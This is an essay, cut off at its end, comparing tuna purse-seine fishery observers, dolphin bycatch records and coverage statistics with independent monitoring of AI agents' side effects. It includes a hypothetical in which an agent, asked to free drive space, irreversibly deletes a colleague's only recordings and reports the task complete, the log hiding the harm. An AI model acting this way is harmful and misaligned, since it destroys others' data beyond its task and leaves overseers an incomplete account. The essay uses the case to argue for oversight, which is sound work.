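# Fishery observers on tuna purse seiners as a model for monitoring the side effects of deployed AI agents

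## Purse-seine bycatch and the side effects of AI agents

A tuna purse seiner is a fishing vessel that encircles a school of fish with a long net and closes the net at the bottom. Purse seiners' share of the catch of skipjack, yellowfin and bigeye, the three main tropical tunas, ranges from 35 per cent in the Indian Ocean to 82 per cent in the eastern Pacific, according to a 2013 review by Hall and Roman for FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. The net closes around everything inside the circle, so crews also bring up sharks, rays, turtles, marlins, small fish and, in the eastern Pacific, dolphins. Bycatch here means the animals a crew catches without trying to, whether it keeps them, throws them back or releases them. (FAO uses the word more narrowly, for animals discarded dead.) The crew's catch record, the logbook, often leaves bycatch out, so many vessels carry an observer,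 a trained person who records catch and bycatch and does not work for the captain.

AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to complete a task with little human direction. It can finish the task but damage something else in the process, and the company that built it or the organisation that uses it usually holds the main record of what it did. Independent monitors might find harms that those records do not show, as fishery observers find animals that logbooks omit.

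### From the school to the sorting belt

Each deployment of the net is a set, and a fishing trip consists of many sets. The crew first has to find tuna. They look for seabirds, dolphins, floating objects or a disturbance on the water, using binoculars, bird radar, sonar and sometimes a helicopter. The skipper then judges the species, the size of the school and the chance of catching it, as ISSF's *Purse Seine Fishing Operations* describes. (ISSF is the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, and the text is part of its guide for observers.)

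If the skipper decides to go ahead, the vessel releases a skiff that holds one end of the net, then steams around the school until it meets the skiff again. Floats keep the top edge at the surface while a weighted line pulls the bottom edge down. A typical net in the eastern Pacific is about 1.3 kilometres long and 180 to 240 metres deep, and can enclose a circle at most about 410 metres across, or some 13 hectares of sea. Laying the net takes seven or eight minutes. The crew then hauls in a steel cable that runs through rings along the bottom edge, which draws the net shut like a purse in another 20 to 25 minutes.

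Non-target animals enter the net during that first half hour in the same way as the tuna, by being inside the circle when it closes. Until the bottom shuts, they can dive under the net or swim out through the gap, and a whale may break through the netting. After that, only fish small enough to squeeze through a mesh of about 11 centimetres get out. Nobody knows how many do, which species they are, or whether they survive. FAO points out that even an observer aboard cannot see these escapes.

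Next, the crew winches most of the net back onto the vessel, until the catch is crowded into a small pocket alongside. They scoop it out with a brailer, a large dip net that lifts two to eight tonnes at a time. Emptying the net takes several hours when the catch is big, and how long an animal waits affects whether it survives after release.

The crew sorts the catch in one of two places. On some vessels, each scoop goes into a hopper, a bin on deck where the crew picks out unwanted animals before opening a hatch to the refrigerated wells below. On others, the scoop empties through the deck onto a conveyor belt, where the crew does the sorting. Animals to be discarded may lie on either deck until the crew has finished storing the tuna. ISSF recommends the hopper as a good place for observers to assess the catch, and warns that without one the type and amount of bycatch in each scoop are difficult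 to assess. Yet FAO reported in 2013 that the belt was replacing the hopper on most vessels.

The bycatch in a purse seine depends heavily on how the crew found the tuna. In a dolphin set, a method used in the eastern Pacific, the crew looks for dolphins because large yellowfin swim with them. Speedboats chase the dolphins towards the vessel and hold them while the net goes around dolphins and tuna together. The crew then closes the bottom of the net and reverses the vessel, which pulls the far edge of the net under water so that the dolphins can leave over it. *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (National Research Council, 1992) notes that dolphins can easily jump over the float line but for some reason will not. Dolphins that tangle in the mesh can drown. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) concedes that one could object to calling the dolphins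 bycatch, since crews encircle them on purpose. It keeps the word because the crew is ultimately after the tuna and releases or discards the dolphins.

A second method uses fish aggregating devices (FADs), drifting rafts that attract tuna and other animals. FAO cites a list of more than 300 fish species that associate with floating objects, so FAD sets tend to have the most mixed catch of any set type. The target is skipjack, but small bigeye and yellowfin are often caught with it. Most of these sets begin before daylight, when the skipper has to judge the school by sonar and echosounder alone.

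Crews also set on free-swimming schools, which have no dolphins or raft to hold them in place. They find the tuna by looking for water that seems to boil or ruffle in a breeze. The school can turn or dive before the net closes, and fishers call a set that comes up empty this way a "skunk" set.

### Two records of the same set

The crew fills in the logbook. In the eastern Pacific, the standard book is the *Seiner Fishing Record and Bridge Log*, from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), the intergovernmental body that manages tuna there. It has a page for each day at sea and a line for each set, with the position, type of school, start and finish, tons of yellowfin, skipjack and "other", and the wells that received the fish. IATTC tells crews that the records help its scientists measure changes in the abundance of tuna and that keeping them is good for the vessel's business.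 The book remains the vessel's private property, and commission staff return it after copying what they need. Large seiners must still submit the data, according to *Eastern Pacific Ocean Purse-seine Logbook Data*, a catalogue entry from NOAA Fisheries, the United States fisheries agency.

The book comes with a completed sample page for a vessel named Maria on 2 March 1990. Maria makes two sets. The first, on spotted dolphins, brings in 25 tons of yellowfin, and the remarks column gives the size of the fish, the distance at which the radar picked up birds, and the fact that half the school got away. The second, on a floating log, brings in 50 tons of tuna, and the remarks cover ten tons given to another boat and the number of a tagged skipjack. The page also notes that the cook was burned. It doesn't record how many dolphins were in the first net, what happened to them, or whether the second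 net held any animals other than tuna. The page shows what IATTC offered crews as a model entry, though it isn't evidence of what real crews wrote.

The instructions do ask for a separate note under remarks about fish dumped from the deck or net. Other forms have more room for discards. The western Pacific logsheet from SPC, the Pacific Community, which the captain signs, has columns for discarded tuna and for discards of other species, so the form's design doesn't explain why sharks are missing when they are left out.

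A likelier cause is that the crew gains nothing by recording discarded animals. According to FAO, crews discard an animal because the species has no market, the individual is too small or damaged, the law forbids keeping it, or hold space is limited and better fish may come. The discarded animal brings in no money, and recording it takes time during the busiest hours of the set. If the species is protected, the entry may also cause trouble for the vessel or the fleet. What crews discard also changes with prices. They keep marlins and some sharks where there are buyers, so they can keep a species on one trip and discard it without recording it on the next.

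Crews tend to keep better records of the fish they sell than of bycatch, as their incentives would lead one to expect. *Assessing Observer Coverage Levels for Estimating Total Bycatch* (Ovando, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logbooks of smaller seiners in the eastern Pacific rarely mention bycatch. *Quantification of "observer effect" in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery* (Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap for a different gear, comparing captains' reports with observers' data on vessels that fish with long lines of baited hooks. The two broadly agreed for most target species, but captains appeared to under-report bycatch and less valuable species by a factor of 1.4 to 5.4. Those factors should not be applied to purse seiners, where several tonnes of mixed fish land on deck at once.

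An observer writes a second record of the same set. According to IATTC's *Identifying Data Sources, Gaps and Incentives for Improving Data Provision* (2025), it covers the catch of each species, whether the crew kept or discarded it, and the size of the animals, with dedicated forms for billfish, turtles, sharks and rays. During a set the observer notes the vessel's operations, then watches the scoops come aboard, estimates how much of each species they contain and tracks what the crew does with the animals it picks out. Draft observer guidelines from the IOTC (2021), the Indian Ocean's tuna commission, list sampling priorities in nearly the reverse of the logbook's order: discarded tuna, species of special interest, other bycatch, and last the tuna that the crew keeps.

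The observer's record also has gaps. One person has to identify species as fast as the crew brails the catch aboard, which ISSF describes as almost always challenging. The eastern Pacific form also lets the observer enter "Mixed" for bony fish when the crew kept some and discarded some, which leaves the discarded amount highly uncertain on vessels of every size.

### An agent and its log

An AI agent works in a loop. After a user gives it a task in ordinary language, the model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished. The log is the record of what the agent was asked, wrote and did.

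The developer or the deployer may hold a log of what an agent does. The developer is the company that builds the model or agent, and the deployer is the organisation or person who uses it in their own systems. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 essay from the research organisation GovAI, Chan writes that companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all inputs and outputs, though privacy and other concerns may keep them from looking. (Chan calls these companies deployers, but here the word means their customers.) If users run an agent on their own hardware, only they can log it, and some will not bother.

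In a hypothetical case, Priya asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes on her office's shared drive so that the nightly backup can run. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes one that nobody has opened for eleven months, measures the free space and reports that the task is complete. The folder held the only recordings of interviews that Tom, a colleague on leave, had spent a winter collecting. Tom is an affected party, meaning someone whose systems, data or time an agent's actions damage, whether or not that person uses the agent. The loss of his recordings is a side effect, meaning a change the agent caused that its task did not require and its user did not want.

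The log of this run contains the request, the list of folders, the delete command, the new figure for free space and the closing report. Every line is accurate, and the run looks like a success. Priya's backup runs. Three weeks later Tom comes back, finds the folder gone and perhaps blames a failing disk, since he sees no sign that an agent was involved. Chan notes that users may have only limited knowledge of what their agents do, that third parties may not know they are dealing with an agent, and that some harmful behaviour becomes recognisable only long after it happened.

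### The comparison and its precedents

In this comparison, the developer's log corresponds to the vessel's logbook, the independent monitor to the observer, and side effects to bycatch. Side effects and bycatch are more alike than they may seem. The agent deliberately deleted the folder to complete its task, much as crews deliberately encircle dolphins to catch yellowfin, and nobody wanted the resulting harm in either case.

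The logbook and the agent's log are less alike. A crew chooses what to write down and can leave out a shark it threw overboard. Software stores an agent's commands automatically, so the log includes the deletion of Tom's folder. But it doesn't show whose files they were or that no copy existed, which are the facts that make the deletion a harm. The agent's closing report is closer to a logbook entry, since it covers only the task. An outside monitor of agents might therefore record less than a fishery observer and interpret more, and might need to hear from people like Tom, whose losses don't appear in the developer's records.

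Published proposals for outside monitoring of AI companies mostly draw on banking, nuclear power and food inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to developers' systems and staff, and cites on-site review in nuclear power, banking, meat production, food and drug manufacturing, food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* draws on bank supervisors and the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and claims that such intense supervision really exists only in those two industries. Large purse seiners in the eastern Pacific have had to carry an observer on every trip since 1993. Observers lack a bank supervisor's discretion to demand documents or impose penalties, so the essay's claim may still hold under its own definition of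 supervision, but the fishery is a strong example of continuous monitoring that neither work uses.

The fishery also differs from those precedents in what its observers examine. According to the essay, supervisors generally assess whether a firm manages its risks properly, and only occasionally examine the risks themselves. A fishery observer counts the animals in set after set, including many small harms that would never amount to an accident, and the side effects of agents may well be similar. But this resemblance is weak support for the fishery model, and there is little earlier work to draw on, so the case for the model has to be argued from the evidence on each side.

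The cases can be compared by asking who held a record of the harm, who noticed it first, and what was missing from every record. In the case of Tom's folder, the developer or the deployer held a record of the deletion, Tom noticed the loss, and no record showed that the recordings were the only ones. When a shark is discarded in front of an observer, the observer holds the record, but the crew probably noticed first. When a fish dies after squeezing through the mesh, nobody records or notices the death, even if an observer is on deck throughout the set.

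## Dolphins in the eastern Pacific: an observer on every large vessel

Crews who set their nets around dolphins knew from the start that some drowned before they could be freed. According to Ballance and colleagues, the first scientific reports of the deaths came later, from Bill Perrin, a graduate student collecting specimens for a study of dolphin taxonomy. The American public began to learn of them in the mid-1960s, and the outcry helped bring about the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, which aimed to reduce the deaths to "insignificant levels approaching zero". In the 1970s American seiners began to carry observers, who counted dead dolphins and took tissue and bone samples. Their data showed that the fishery mostly killed spotted and spinner dolphins, and that some of these came from populations physically distinct from those elsewhere.

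### From a sample of trips to every trip

At first, observers sailed on only some of the trips, so scientists had to estimate the fleet's total dolphin deaths from those trips. For 1979 to 1992, the estimates in IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) are based on observed deaths per set. For example, if observers saw 5,000 deaths in 1,000 sets and the fleet made 10,000 sets on dolphins that year, the estimate would be 50,000 deaths.

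This works poorly when deaths are unevenly spread, as they were here. Most of the deaths occurred in a small number of sets, and hundreds of dolphins could drown in a single "disaster set", as fishers called them. An estimate could change greatly depending on whether an observer was aboard for one. For the central stock of common dolphins in 1984, IATTC estimates 7,403 deaths with a standard error of 5,093, which makes the estimate very imprecise. (A stock is a population that managers treat as a unit.) The standard error also leaves out any observer effect. If crews took more care when someone was watching, the true totals were higher than the estimates.

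Figures for the early years are even less certain. Ballance and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 550,000 dolphin deaths in 1961, but they add that nobody knows the exact numbers for the 1960s and 1970s, only that hundreds of thousands died each year.

IATTC began its own dolphin programme in 1979, modelled on the American one. By the late 1980s, 40 to 50 per cent of trips by non-American seiners carried an observer, enough to estimate total dolphin deaths reliably. In 1988 Congress required an observer on every trip by an American seiner in the fishery. In 1992 the United States and nine other countries signed the La Jolla Agreement, a voluntary deal to raise observer coverage, accept a limit on dolphin deaths for each vessel and lower the overall limit each year.

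The countries then signed a binding treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, in May 1998, and it took effect on 15 February 1999, when Mexico became the fourth to ratify it, according to *Historical Events in Reducing Dolphin Mortality*, a fact sheet from the American fisheries service. The treaty requires an observer on every fishing trip in the area by a purse seiner with a carrying capacity above 363 metric tons. American law treats smaller vessels as unable to set nets around dolphins.

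Full coverage has been required since 1993, but another American government paper, *Background on the Tuna/Dolphin Issue*, dates actual full coverage to 1995. Since 1993, IATTC has added up the dolphin deaths that observers recorded, adjusting only for unobserved trips in 2001–2003 and during the pandemic.

### The series of deaths

The table gives selected years. The 1961 figure is the peak estimate that Ballance and colleagues cite, and the rest are from IATTC. Up to 2008, the percentages cover only trips with IATTC's own observers aboard.

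| Year | Dolphin deaths | Dolphin sets with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | about 550,000 | unknown |
| 1979 | 21,331 | unknown |
| 1986 | 132,169 | 38.1% |
| 1989 | 98,451 | 44.9% |
| 1990 | 53,874 | 54.2% |
| 1991 | 27,127 | 61.9% |
| 1992 | 15,539 | 73.4% |
| 1993 | 3,601 | 84.3% |
| 1999 | 1,348 | 91.0% |
| 2017 | 688 | 96.2% |
| 2022 | 965 | 96.0% |
| 2023 | 828 | 96.2% |
| 2024 | 859 | 96.1% |

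In 2024 observers sailed on all 1,052 trips by large seiners. Crews made 10,554 sets on dolphins, and 96.1 per cent of those sets killed none. The remaining sets, roughly 410, killed 859 dolphins, an average of about two per set, so sets that kill large numbers of dolphins have more or less disappeared.

Deaths have also stopped declining. They reached their lowest point in 2017 and have since ranged from about 690 to 970 a year. IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports 942 deaths in 2025 for vessels with limits, and 585 in 2026 up to 29 July. The rate in both years is 0.08 deaths per set, the same as in 2023 and 2024.

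### What the observer does in each set

The treaty *Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Programme*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2005, sets out an observer's rights aboard. During the chase the observer may look at the radar screen and the satellite navigation, and use the vessel's high-powered binoculars if the crew doesn't need them. When the net comes in, the observer may stand on the working deck and examine any animal the crew brings aboard. The observer's food and lodging must equal the crew's. Captains, crew and owners may not obstruct, intimidate or bribe the observer.

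The observer counts the dolphins that died in the set and assigns them to stocks. The observer also records major gear failures, net canopies (billows of netting that trap dolphins beneath them) and net collapses (where two sides of the net come together). During backdown, the crew reverses the vessel so that dolphins can leave over the sunken edge of the net. The observer notes how long this took, when it ended and how many live dolphins were still in the net afterwards. Crews must finish backdown no later than 30 minutes after sunset. The observer also records any use of explosives, which crews once used to herd dolphins.

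Just before the crew scoops the tuna from the net, the observer decides whether the catch is dolphin-safe under the international agreement, meaning that no observed dolphin died or was seriously injured in that set. The crew stores qualifying and non-qualifying tuna in separate wells, and the observer records them on separate forms that accompany the fish from the vessel to the market.

Once a week the observer also prepares a report of dolphin deaths by stock, which the crew must transmit. IATTC received 5,130 of the 5,134 reports due in 2024. The observer must show the captain the vessel's running total, and the captain may add comments to the observer's trip report, but only the observer's data determine whether the vessel has reached its limit. A government that disputes the data must bring evidence to a review panel, and the member countries then decide together whether to change the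 record.

### A death limit for each vessel

The treaty caps deaths across the fleet at 5,000 a year. IATTC's director holds back 2 per cent for exceptional cases, and the other 4,900 are divided equally among the vessels that ask for a limit and qualify for one:

limit per vessel = 4,900 ÷ number of qualifying vessels

In 2024, 119 vessels asked for limits, so the average limit was 41 dolphins. For 2026, 103 vessels asked, which raised the average to 47. To qualify, a vessel needs the required safety gear, a trained crew and a captain on the approved list. The equal shares go to governments, which can give a vessel more than the average only if it has a better record than the fleet as a whole. A vessel that makes no dolphin set before 1 April normally loses its limit for the year, which discourages owners from asking for limits they don't intend to use.

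A vessel that reaches its limit must stop setting on dolphins, though it can still catch tuna in other ways. Vessels below their own limits must also stop setting on dolphins if their country's fleet uses up the country's total. If deaths in any one stock exceed 0.1 per cent of the minimum estimate of its size, every vessel must stop setting on that stock and on mixed schools that contain it. In 2025, the eastern spinner dolphin was the stock nearest its cap, with 265 deaths by 21 September against a cap of 655.

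For most vessels the limits are now loose. No vessel exceeded its limit in 2024. In 2025 the average vessel with a limit killed 9.5 dolphins and was allowed about 45. Twenty-seven vessels killed none, and three killed more than 30. Annual dolphin deaths across the fleet had already been below 5,000 for six years when the treaty took effect, and the cap has stayed at 5,000 since. It would prevent a return to the death toll of the 1980s, but it gives an ordinary crew little reason to reduce dolphin deaths from ten to five.

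### Who supplies the observers and who pays

At least half the observers on each country's vessels must come from IATTC, and the rest may come from that country's own programme. In 2024 IATTC supplied observers for 627 trips (60 per cent), national programmes for 389 (37 per cent) and the western Pacific's regional programme for 36 (3 per cent). National observers must collect the same information in the same way and give IATTC copies of their raw data. IATTC gives each government the raw data from its vessels' trips. Both sides therefore have copies, and statisticians can compare the records of IATTC and national observers for signs of distortion.

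Vessel owners pay an annual fee based on the vessel's carrying capacity. The fee goes to the programme, which assigns the observer. A vessel whose fee is unpaid gets no observer and so cannot legally fish in the eastern Pacific. This seems a sensible way to have an industry pay for its own monitoring, since the captain neither hires nor pays the observer.

IATTC's *Note from the Chairperson*, prepared for a meeting in August 2026, describes two years of disagreement over how to split the observer programme's cost between the dolphin agreement and IATTC's general budget. Much of what observers now collect serves IATTC's other work, such as managing tuna, and the old split didn't reflect that. In August 2025 the member countries could not agree on a full budget for 2026. In October they settled on higher vessel fees, some money from accumulated surplus and better pay for observers. The chairperson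 calls this essentially a transitional solution. The split was still unresolved ahead of the 2026 meeting.

### How infractions are reviewed

After a trip, IATTC's staff send the observer's summary to the government whose flag the vessel flies. They report some kinds of possible infraction to that government automatically, and send others first to the International Review Panel, which includes governments and elected representatives of the industry and of environmental groups. The panel can make recommendations, but only the flag government can impose penalties.

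At its two meetings in 2024, the panel covered 1,125 trips and 11,156 dolphin sets and identified eight possible infractions: four trips with a captain who was not on the approved list, two without the required floodlight, and two cases of interference with an observer. By late September 2025, none had led to a sanction. Ecuador dismissed three of the captain cases because the captain had attended the training and made no dolphin sets on the trip. It dismissed the other captain case and both floodlight cases because the documents it received contained erasures or amendments and could not serve as legal evidence. The two interference cases were still under investigation.

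Eight possible infractions in more than a thousand trips is very few, which is consistent with the low death counts. But the review procedure probably deters crews less than its formality suggests. A crew that breaks a rule answers to its own government, and the evidence may be rejected because of a correction in the paperwork. The vessel limit is a stronger threat because it applies as soon as the vessel's count of dolphin deaths reaches it.

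### What brought the deaths down

Fishers developed the most important techniques themselves. A San Diego captain is thought to have first used backdown on a dolphin set in 1959, and it spread quickly through the San Diego fleet after 1961. In 1971 Captain Harold Medina tried a panel of finer mesh in the part of the net where dolphins leave, to keep their flippers and snouts from catching. By 1973 owners had voluntarily fitted it to 60 to 70 per cent of American seiners. By 1975 backdown released about 95 per cent of the dolphins in the net, and crews freed another 3 per cent by other means. But millions of dolphins were going into nets, so the remaining 2 per cent was still a very large number.

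Dolphin deaths fell in the late 1970s and rose again in the 1980s, although backdown and the Medina panel were by then well known. Stricter American rules in 1981 were one reason many owners registered their vessels elsewhere or left the fishery, while other countries' fleets grew. In 1986 foreign fleets killed more than 110,000 dolphins and the American fleet fewer than 21,000, according to the American fact sheet, so rules for one country's vessels could not solve the problem. The foreign fleets were also larger by then, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse each crew was.

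Observers' records helped show what to change. In a sample of 20,722 dolphin sets from 1979 to 1988, the 10 per cent made at night accounted for 30 per cent of the deaths, because crews could not control the net well in the dark. Floodlights reduced the deaths, and the ban on sets after sundown followed. Finding the link between night sets and deaths required observers to record the time of each set as well as the number of dolphins killed.

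Annual deaths dropped by 84 per cent between 1989 and 1992, from about 98,000 to under 16,000. This was before every large vessel had to carry an observer, and mostly before the individual limits, but the market had already changed. In 1987 an activist working undercover on a Panamanian seiner filmed dolphins dying in the net, and American television showed the footage. In April 1990 the three largest American canners stopped buying tuna caught on dolphins. Congress created the legal "dolphin-safe" label the same year, and in February 1991 the United States embargoed tuna from Mexico, and later from eleven other countries. The timing suggests that buyers and trade law contributed a lot to the decline. Observers also contributed, because the high totals of the late 1980s came from their records, but it took the activist's film to make people angry.

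Crews set on dolphins less often during these years, and they also became more skilful. The share of dolphin sets with no deaths rose from 45 to 73 per cent between 1989 and 1992, and net collapses fell from 30 to 22 per cent of sets. Since 1980, IATTC had been running seminars to teach captains how to avoid collapses and canopies and recognise dangerous currents. Captains must now attend one before joining the approved list.

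Between 1992 and 1993 deaths fell by another 77 per cent. Vessel limits and the observer requirement arrived together, so we cannot separate their effects using these figures. It also makes little sense to try, because a limit of 41 dolphins only works if someone other than the captain counts the deaths, and a count without consequences would give the captain little reason to change. Ballance and colleagues credit gear and fishing practice with the biggest reductions, and call the vessel limits "remarkably successful" because each captain's own results decided whether he could go on setting on dolphins.

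Access to the American market gave governments a reason to accept all this. They expected the United States to lift its embargoes and widen its dolphin-safe label to include tuna from dolphin sets in which no dolphin died. Congress did allow imports from countries that comply with the agreement, and NMFS, the American fisheries service, renewed the necessary findings for seven countries for the year to March 2027, partly on information from IATTC. But the United States did not widen the label, because of a dispute about harm that observers do not count.

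### Harm outside the count

By 1993 scientists had enough data to estimate that the fishery had reduced the two worst-hit stocks to well under their original size, with eastern spinner dolphins at 44 per cent and northeastern offshore spotted dolphins at 19 per cent. With so few deaths after that, American government scientists expected both stocks to grow by about 4 per cent a year. Surveys from research ships in 1998 to 2000 found growth of only about 1.7 per cent a year for the spotted dolphins and 1.4 per cent for the spinners, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

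Recorded deaths are far too few to explain why the northeastern spotted stock grew by 1.7 per cent a year instead of the expected 4 per cent. The surveys put the stock at about 641,000, so the shortfall is nearly 15,000 dolphins a year. Observers recorded 298 deaths in that stock in 1998 and 358 in 1999. Either something else was killing dolphins or preventing births, or the expected growth rate was wrong.

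One possible cause of the gap is the chase itself. In those years crews made more than 5,000 sets a year on northeastern spotted dolphins, chasing 6.8 million animals and encircling 2 million, counting repeats. The average dolphin was chased 10.6 times and captured 3.2 times a year. At that rate, one lost dolphin or missed birth for every 460 or so animals chased would account for the whole gap, and nobody on deck would be likely to notice it.

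The most direct evidence of deaths that observers missed concerns calves. A dolphin calf saves energy by swimming close beside its mother, who has to work harder as a result, and the pair may not be able to hold that position in a fast chase. Among 77,361 spotted dolphins that died in 9,397 sets between 1973 and 1990, 75 to 95 per cent of the nursing mothers had no calf with them. If the missing calves died, 14 per cent more calves were killed than observers reported. Estimates of the shortfall range from tens to 8,300 calves a year.

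The observers' records made this estimate possible, although no observer saw the calves go missing. The 14 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the present, because it compares missing calves with calves that died in the net. Deaths in the net have fallen by more than 99 per cent since the peak, but crews still make over 10,000 dolphin sets a year. If separation depends on how often crews chase dolphins, missing calves could now outnumber deaths in the net.

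Other studies looked at births. Depleted populations usually breed faster because there is more food for each animal, but dolphins in the more heavily fished areas bred more slowly and matured later. Aerial photographs from 1987 to 2003 showed a smaller proportion of spotted dolphin calves in years with more sets, but no such pattern in spinners. Skin and blubber samples from 212 female spotted dolphins showed that pregnancy was less common where there had been more fishing nearby. These are correlations, as Ballance and colleagues acknowledge. Crews fish where they find the most tuna, and those places may differ in other ways that affect breeding.

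IATTC replied in a 2002 letter to the American commerce secretary. It argued that populations in the hundreds of thousands with so few deaths should be expected to grow slowly, and that the American scientists had expected too much. The ocean may also have changed and now support fewer dolphins. One modelling study found equal support for the fishery and for ecosystem changes as the cause of the slow growth. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 gave higher numbers. A population model that combined them with the death records indicated that both stocks were growing, but the surveys alone did not rule out zero growth.

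Congress had made the wider definition of the dolphin-safe label conditional on research into whether chasing and encircling dolphins had a "significant adverse impact" on depleted stocks. The research did not settle the question, but on 31 December 2002 the commerce secretary found no such impact. Environmental groups sued the same day, and in 2004 a federal court ordered the old definition to stand because the secretary had repeatedly failed to follow Congress's instructions. Tuna from a trip with any dolphin sets still cannot carry the American label, whatever the observer recorded in those sets.

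Pearson, Castro and colleagues (2023) note in *Scientific Experiment to Evaluate Dolphin Cow-Calf Separation During Purse Seine Fishing Operations* that the two stocks have not grown as projected. To study whether fishing separates calves from their mothers, the team flew drones over 37 chases and 70 encirclements, on trips aboard one Mexican seiner in 2023, another trip in 2024 and one aboard a Panamanian seiner in 2025. They followed calves in nearly every set they filmed. In October 2025 their report on the Mexican trips was still under internal review, and IATTC planned to present the effect on population growth in 2026. The tuna industry paid for the work. The crews also knew that scientists were filming them, so the drones may have recorded more careful chases than usual.

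### The price of full coverage

Nobody has produced a new estimate of dolphin numbers since the 2006 survey. IATTC calculates that fishing in 2024 killed 0.02 per cent of northeastern spotted dolphins and 0.04 per cent of eastern spinners, but it divides the deaths by population estimates from a model of the years 1986 to 2006. The stock caps also depend on old abundance figures.

Ballance and colleagues blame this partly on full coverage. They argue that counting deaths in the net leaves too little money and attention for surveys and for research into other effects on dolphins. They would like a study of how much coverage is necessary, provided that crews behave the same way when no observer is aboard.

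The argument about attention is convincing, but the one about money is weaker. Full coverage cost about 1.6 million dollars a year when the argument was made, and one year's survey with two ships would cost 11 to 15 million. Halving coverage would save 0.8 million a year, so it would take at least fourteen years to pay for a single survey, and scientists recommend surveys over several years in a row. The money also came from different sources, since vessel fees support the observers, while the American government ran the surveys until it stopped. Reducing the number of observers would not have obliged anyone to restart the surveys.

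Observers may make a cheaper method possible by collecting genetic samples. Close-kin mark-recapture estimates the size of a population from how often close relatives turn up in the samples, because two randomly chosen animals are more likely to be parent and offspring in a small population. IATTC's *Dolphin research projects* (2025) sets out a plan for observers and crews to sample 50 to 100 dead dolphins of each species, with observers paid a bonus of 200 dollars a trip. The proposed second phase would cost about 811,000 dollars, roughly half a year of full coverage at the 2021 price. It would test the sampling and develop the genetic tools, so an estimate of dolphin numbers would still be some way off.

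## Small purse seiners: what logbooks omit and how many trips must be watched

Purse seiners that can carry no more than 363 metric tons of fish can work in the eastern Pacific without an observer. They catch the same tunas as the large vessels, along with dolphinfish, wahoo, sharks, rays and turtles, but their logbooks rarely include anything except tuna. Nobody records the bycatch on most of their trips, so scientists have to estimate it from the trips that carried an observer. The quality of the estimate depends on the number of those trips and which vessels made them.

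Ovando and colleagues tested such estimates for IATTC with records from 2022 to 2024. Observers had watched 38 per cent of the small vessels' sets and 34 per cent of their trips. The observers worked for IATTC, national programmes or a voluntary programme called TUNACONS. All the observed vessels flew Ecuador's flag, and most were near the top of the size range. IATTC sorts purse seiners into six classes by capacity, with the large vessels in class 6. On Ecuador's vessels, observers covered about 75 per cent of the sets in class 5, 30 per cent in class 4 and under 5 per cent in class 3. They never sailed on vessels in the two smallest classes, and they covered a smaller share of the sets made close to shore.

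### From the watched sets to the whole fleet

The estimate for each species combines a count with an extrapolation:

estimated total = observed catch + (mean catch per observed set × number of unobserved sets)

IATTC estimated dolphin deaths in essentially this way before every large vessel carried an observer. Scientists know the number of unobserved sets because crews record their sets in the logbook, even when they don't record the sharks they catch.

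The result always equals the mean catch per observed set multiplied by the total number of sets, so any error in that mean carries over to the estimate. The mean can be wrong by chance if observers happen to sail on trips with unusually many or few sharks, and more coverage reduces that error. It can also be biased if the observed vessels fish in different places or in different ways from the rest, and more coverage of the same vessels does not correct that bias.

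### A check against the tuna catch

Nobody recorded the bycatch in the unobserved sets, so Ovando and colleagues could not check their estimates of it. They could check estimates of tuna, which crews do log. They trained a statistical model on the observed sets to predict the catch of each tuna species from the vessel's capacity, the location and the month. They then compared the model's total predicted catch for the unobserved sets with the logbooks. The predicted annual totals were too high or too low by an average of 27 per cent. For bullet tuna, the model predicted much less than the crews had reported.

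The team concluded that the observed sets represented the fleet well enough to estimate the tuna catch, but an average error of 27 per cent seems large for the species that crews look for on every trip. The team also warned that the result does not apply to bycatch, since sharks may live in places where the observed vessels seldom fish.

Errors in the records probably account for some of the 27 per cent. *Bias-Adjusting Observer Species Composition Estimates of Tuna Caught by Purse-Seiners* (Lennert-Cody, De La Cadena and colleagues, 2025) compared observers' estimates on large vessels with samples that technicians took in port. As the crew unloaded a well, the technicians identified every fish in one of every thirty containers. For the same wells, observers tended to report too much bigeye and yellowfin and too little skipjack. Their bigeye estimates were closer to the samples on vessels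 with a hopper, where the catch is easier to see. If observers misjudge the mix of tunas, the check can fail even when the observed trips are typical of the fleet.

### Hiding part of a complete record

The large vessels offered a better test because they carry an observer on every trip, so the true totals are known. Ovando and colleagues chose large vessels that resembled the small ones, with capacities under 600 tons and sets in the same waters. They checked that bycatch varied about as much in both groups. The standard deviation of the catch per set, averaged over species, was 10.3 times the mean on the large vessels and 11.3 times on the small ones. Ratios this high mean that most sets catch none of a given species and a few catch many.

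The team then pretended that only some of the large vessels' trips had carried an observer. They drew a random share of trips, from 5 to 95 per cent, estimated each species' total catch from those trips alone, and compared the estimate with the real total. They repeated this 42 times at each level of coverage.

With 34 per cent of trips observed, the typical error across all species was about 25 per cent. It was only about 10 per cent for silky sharks and was also low for dolphinfish and wahoo, but it was over 100 per cent for some thresher sharks. The error fell slowly as coverage increased. Getting it below 50 per cent for every species required observing 85 per cent of trips, and getting it near 25 per cent for the bigeye thresher required more than 80 per cent. The team therefore advised that coverage of 30 to 40 per cent may be enough for common species, but that rare ones such as the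 oceanic whitetip shark, the bigeye thresher and manta and devil rays probably need more than 80 per cent.

The difference comes mostly from how often each species appears. Observers on the large vessels see dolphinfish thousands of times a year, but in many years they report bigeye threshers fewer than ten times across the whole fleet of large vessels.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Two formulas show why a programme can easily detect a rare harm and still measure it badly. Let k be the number of harmful events in a year and c the coverage, meaning the fraction of trips that carry an observer. Assume that observers are placed at random and that each event falls on a trip independently of the others.

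Each event has a chance of 1 − c of happening where nobody is watching. The chance that all k events do so is (1 − c)^k, so

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − c)^k

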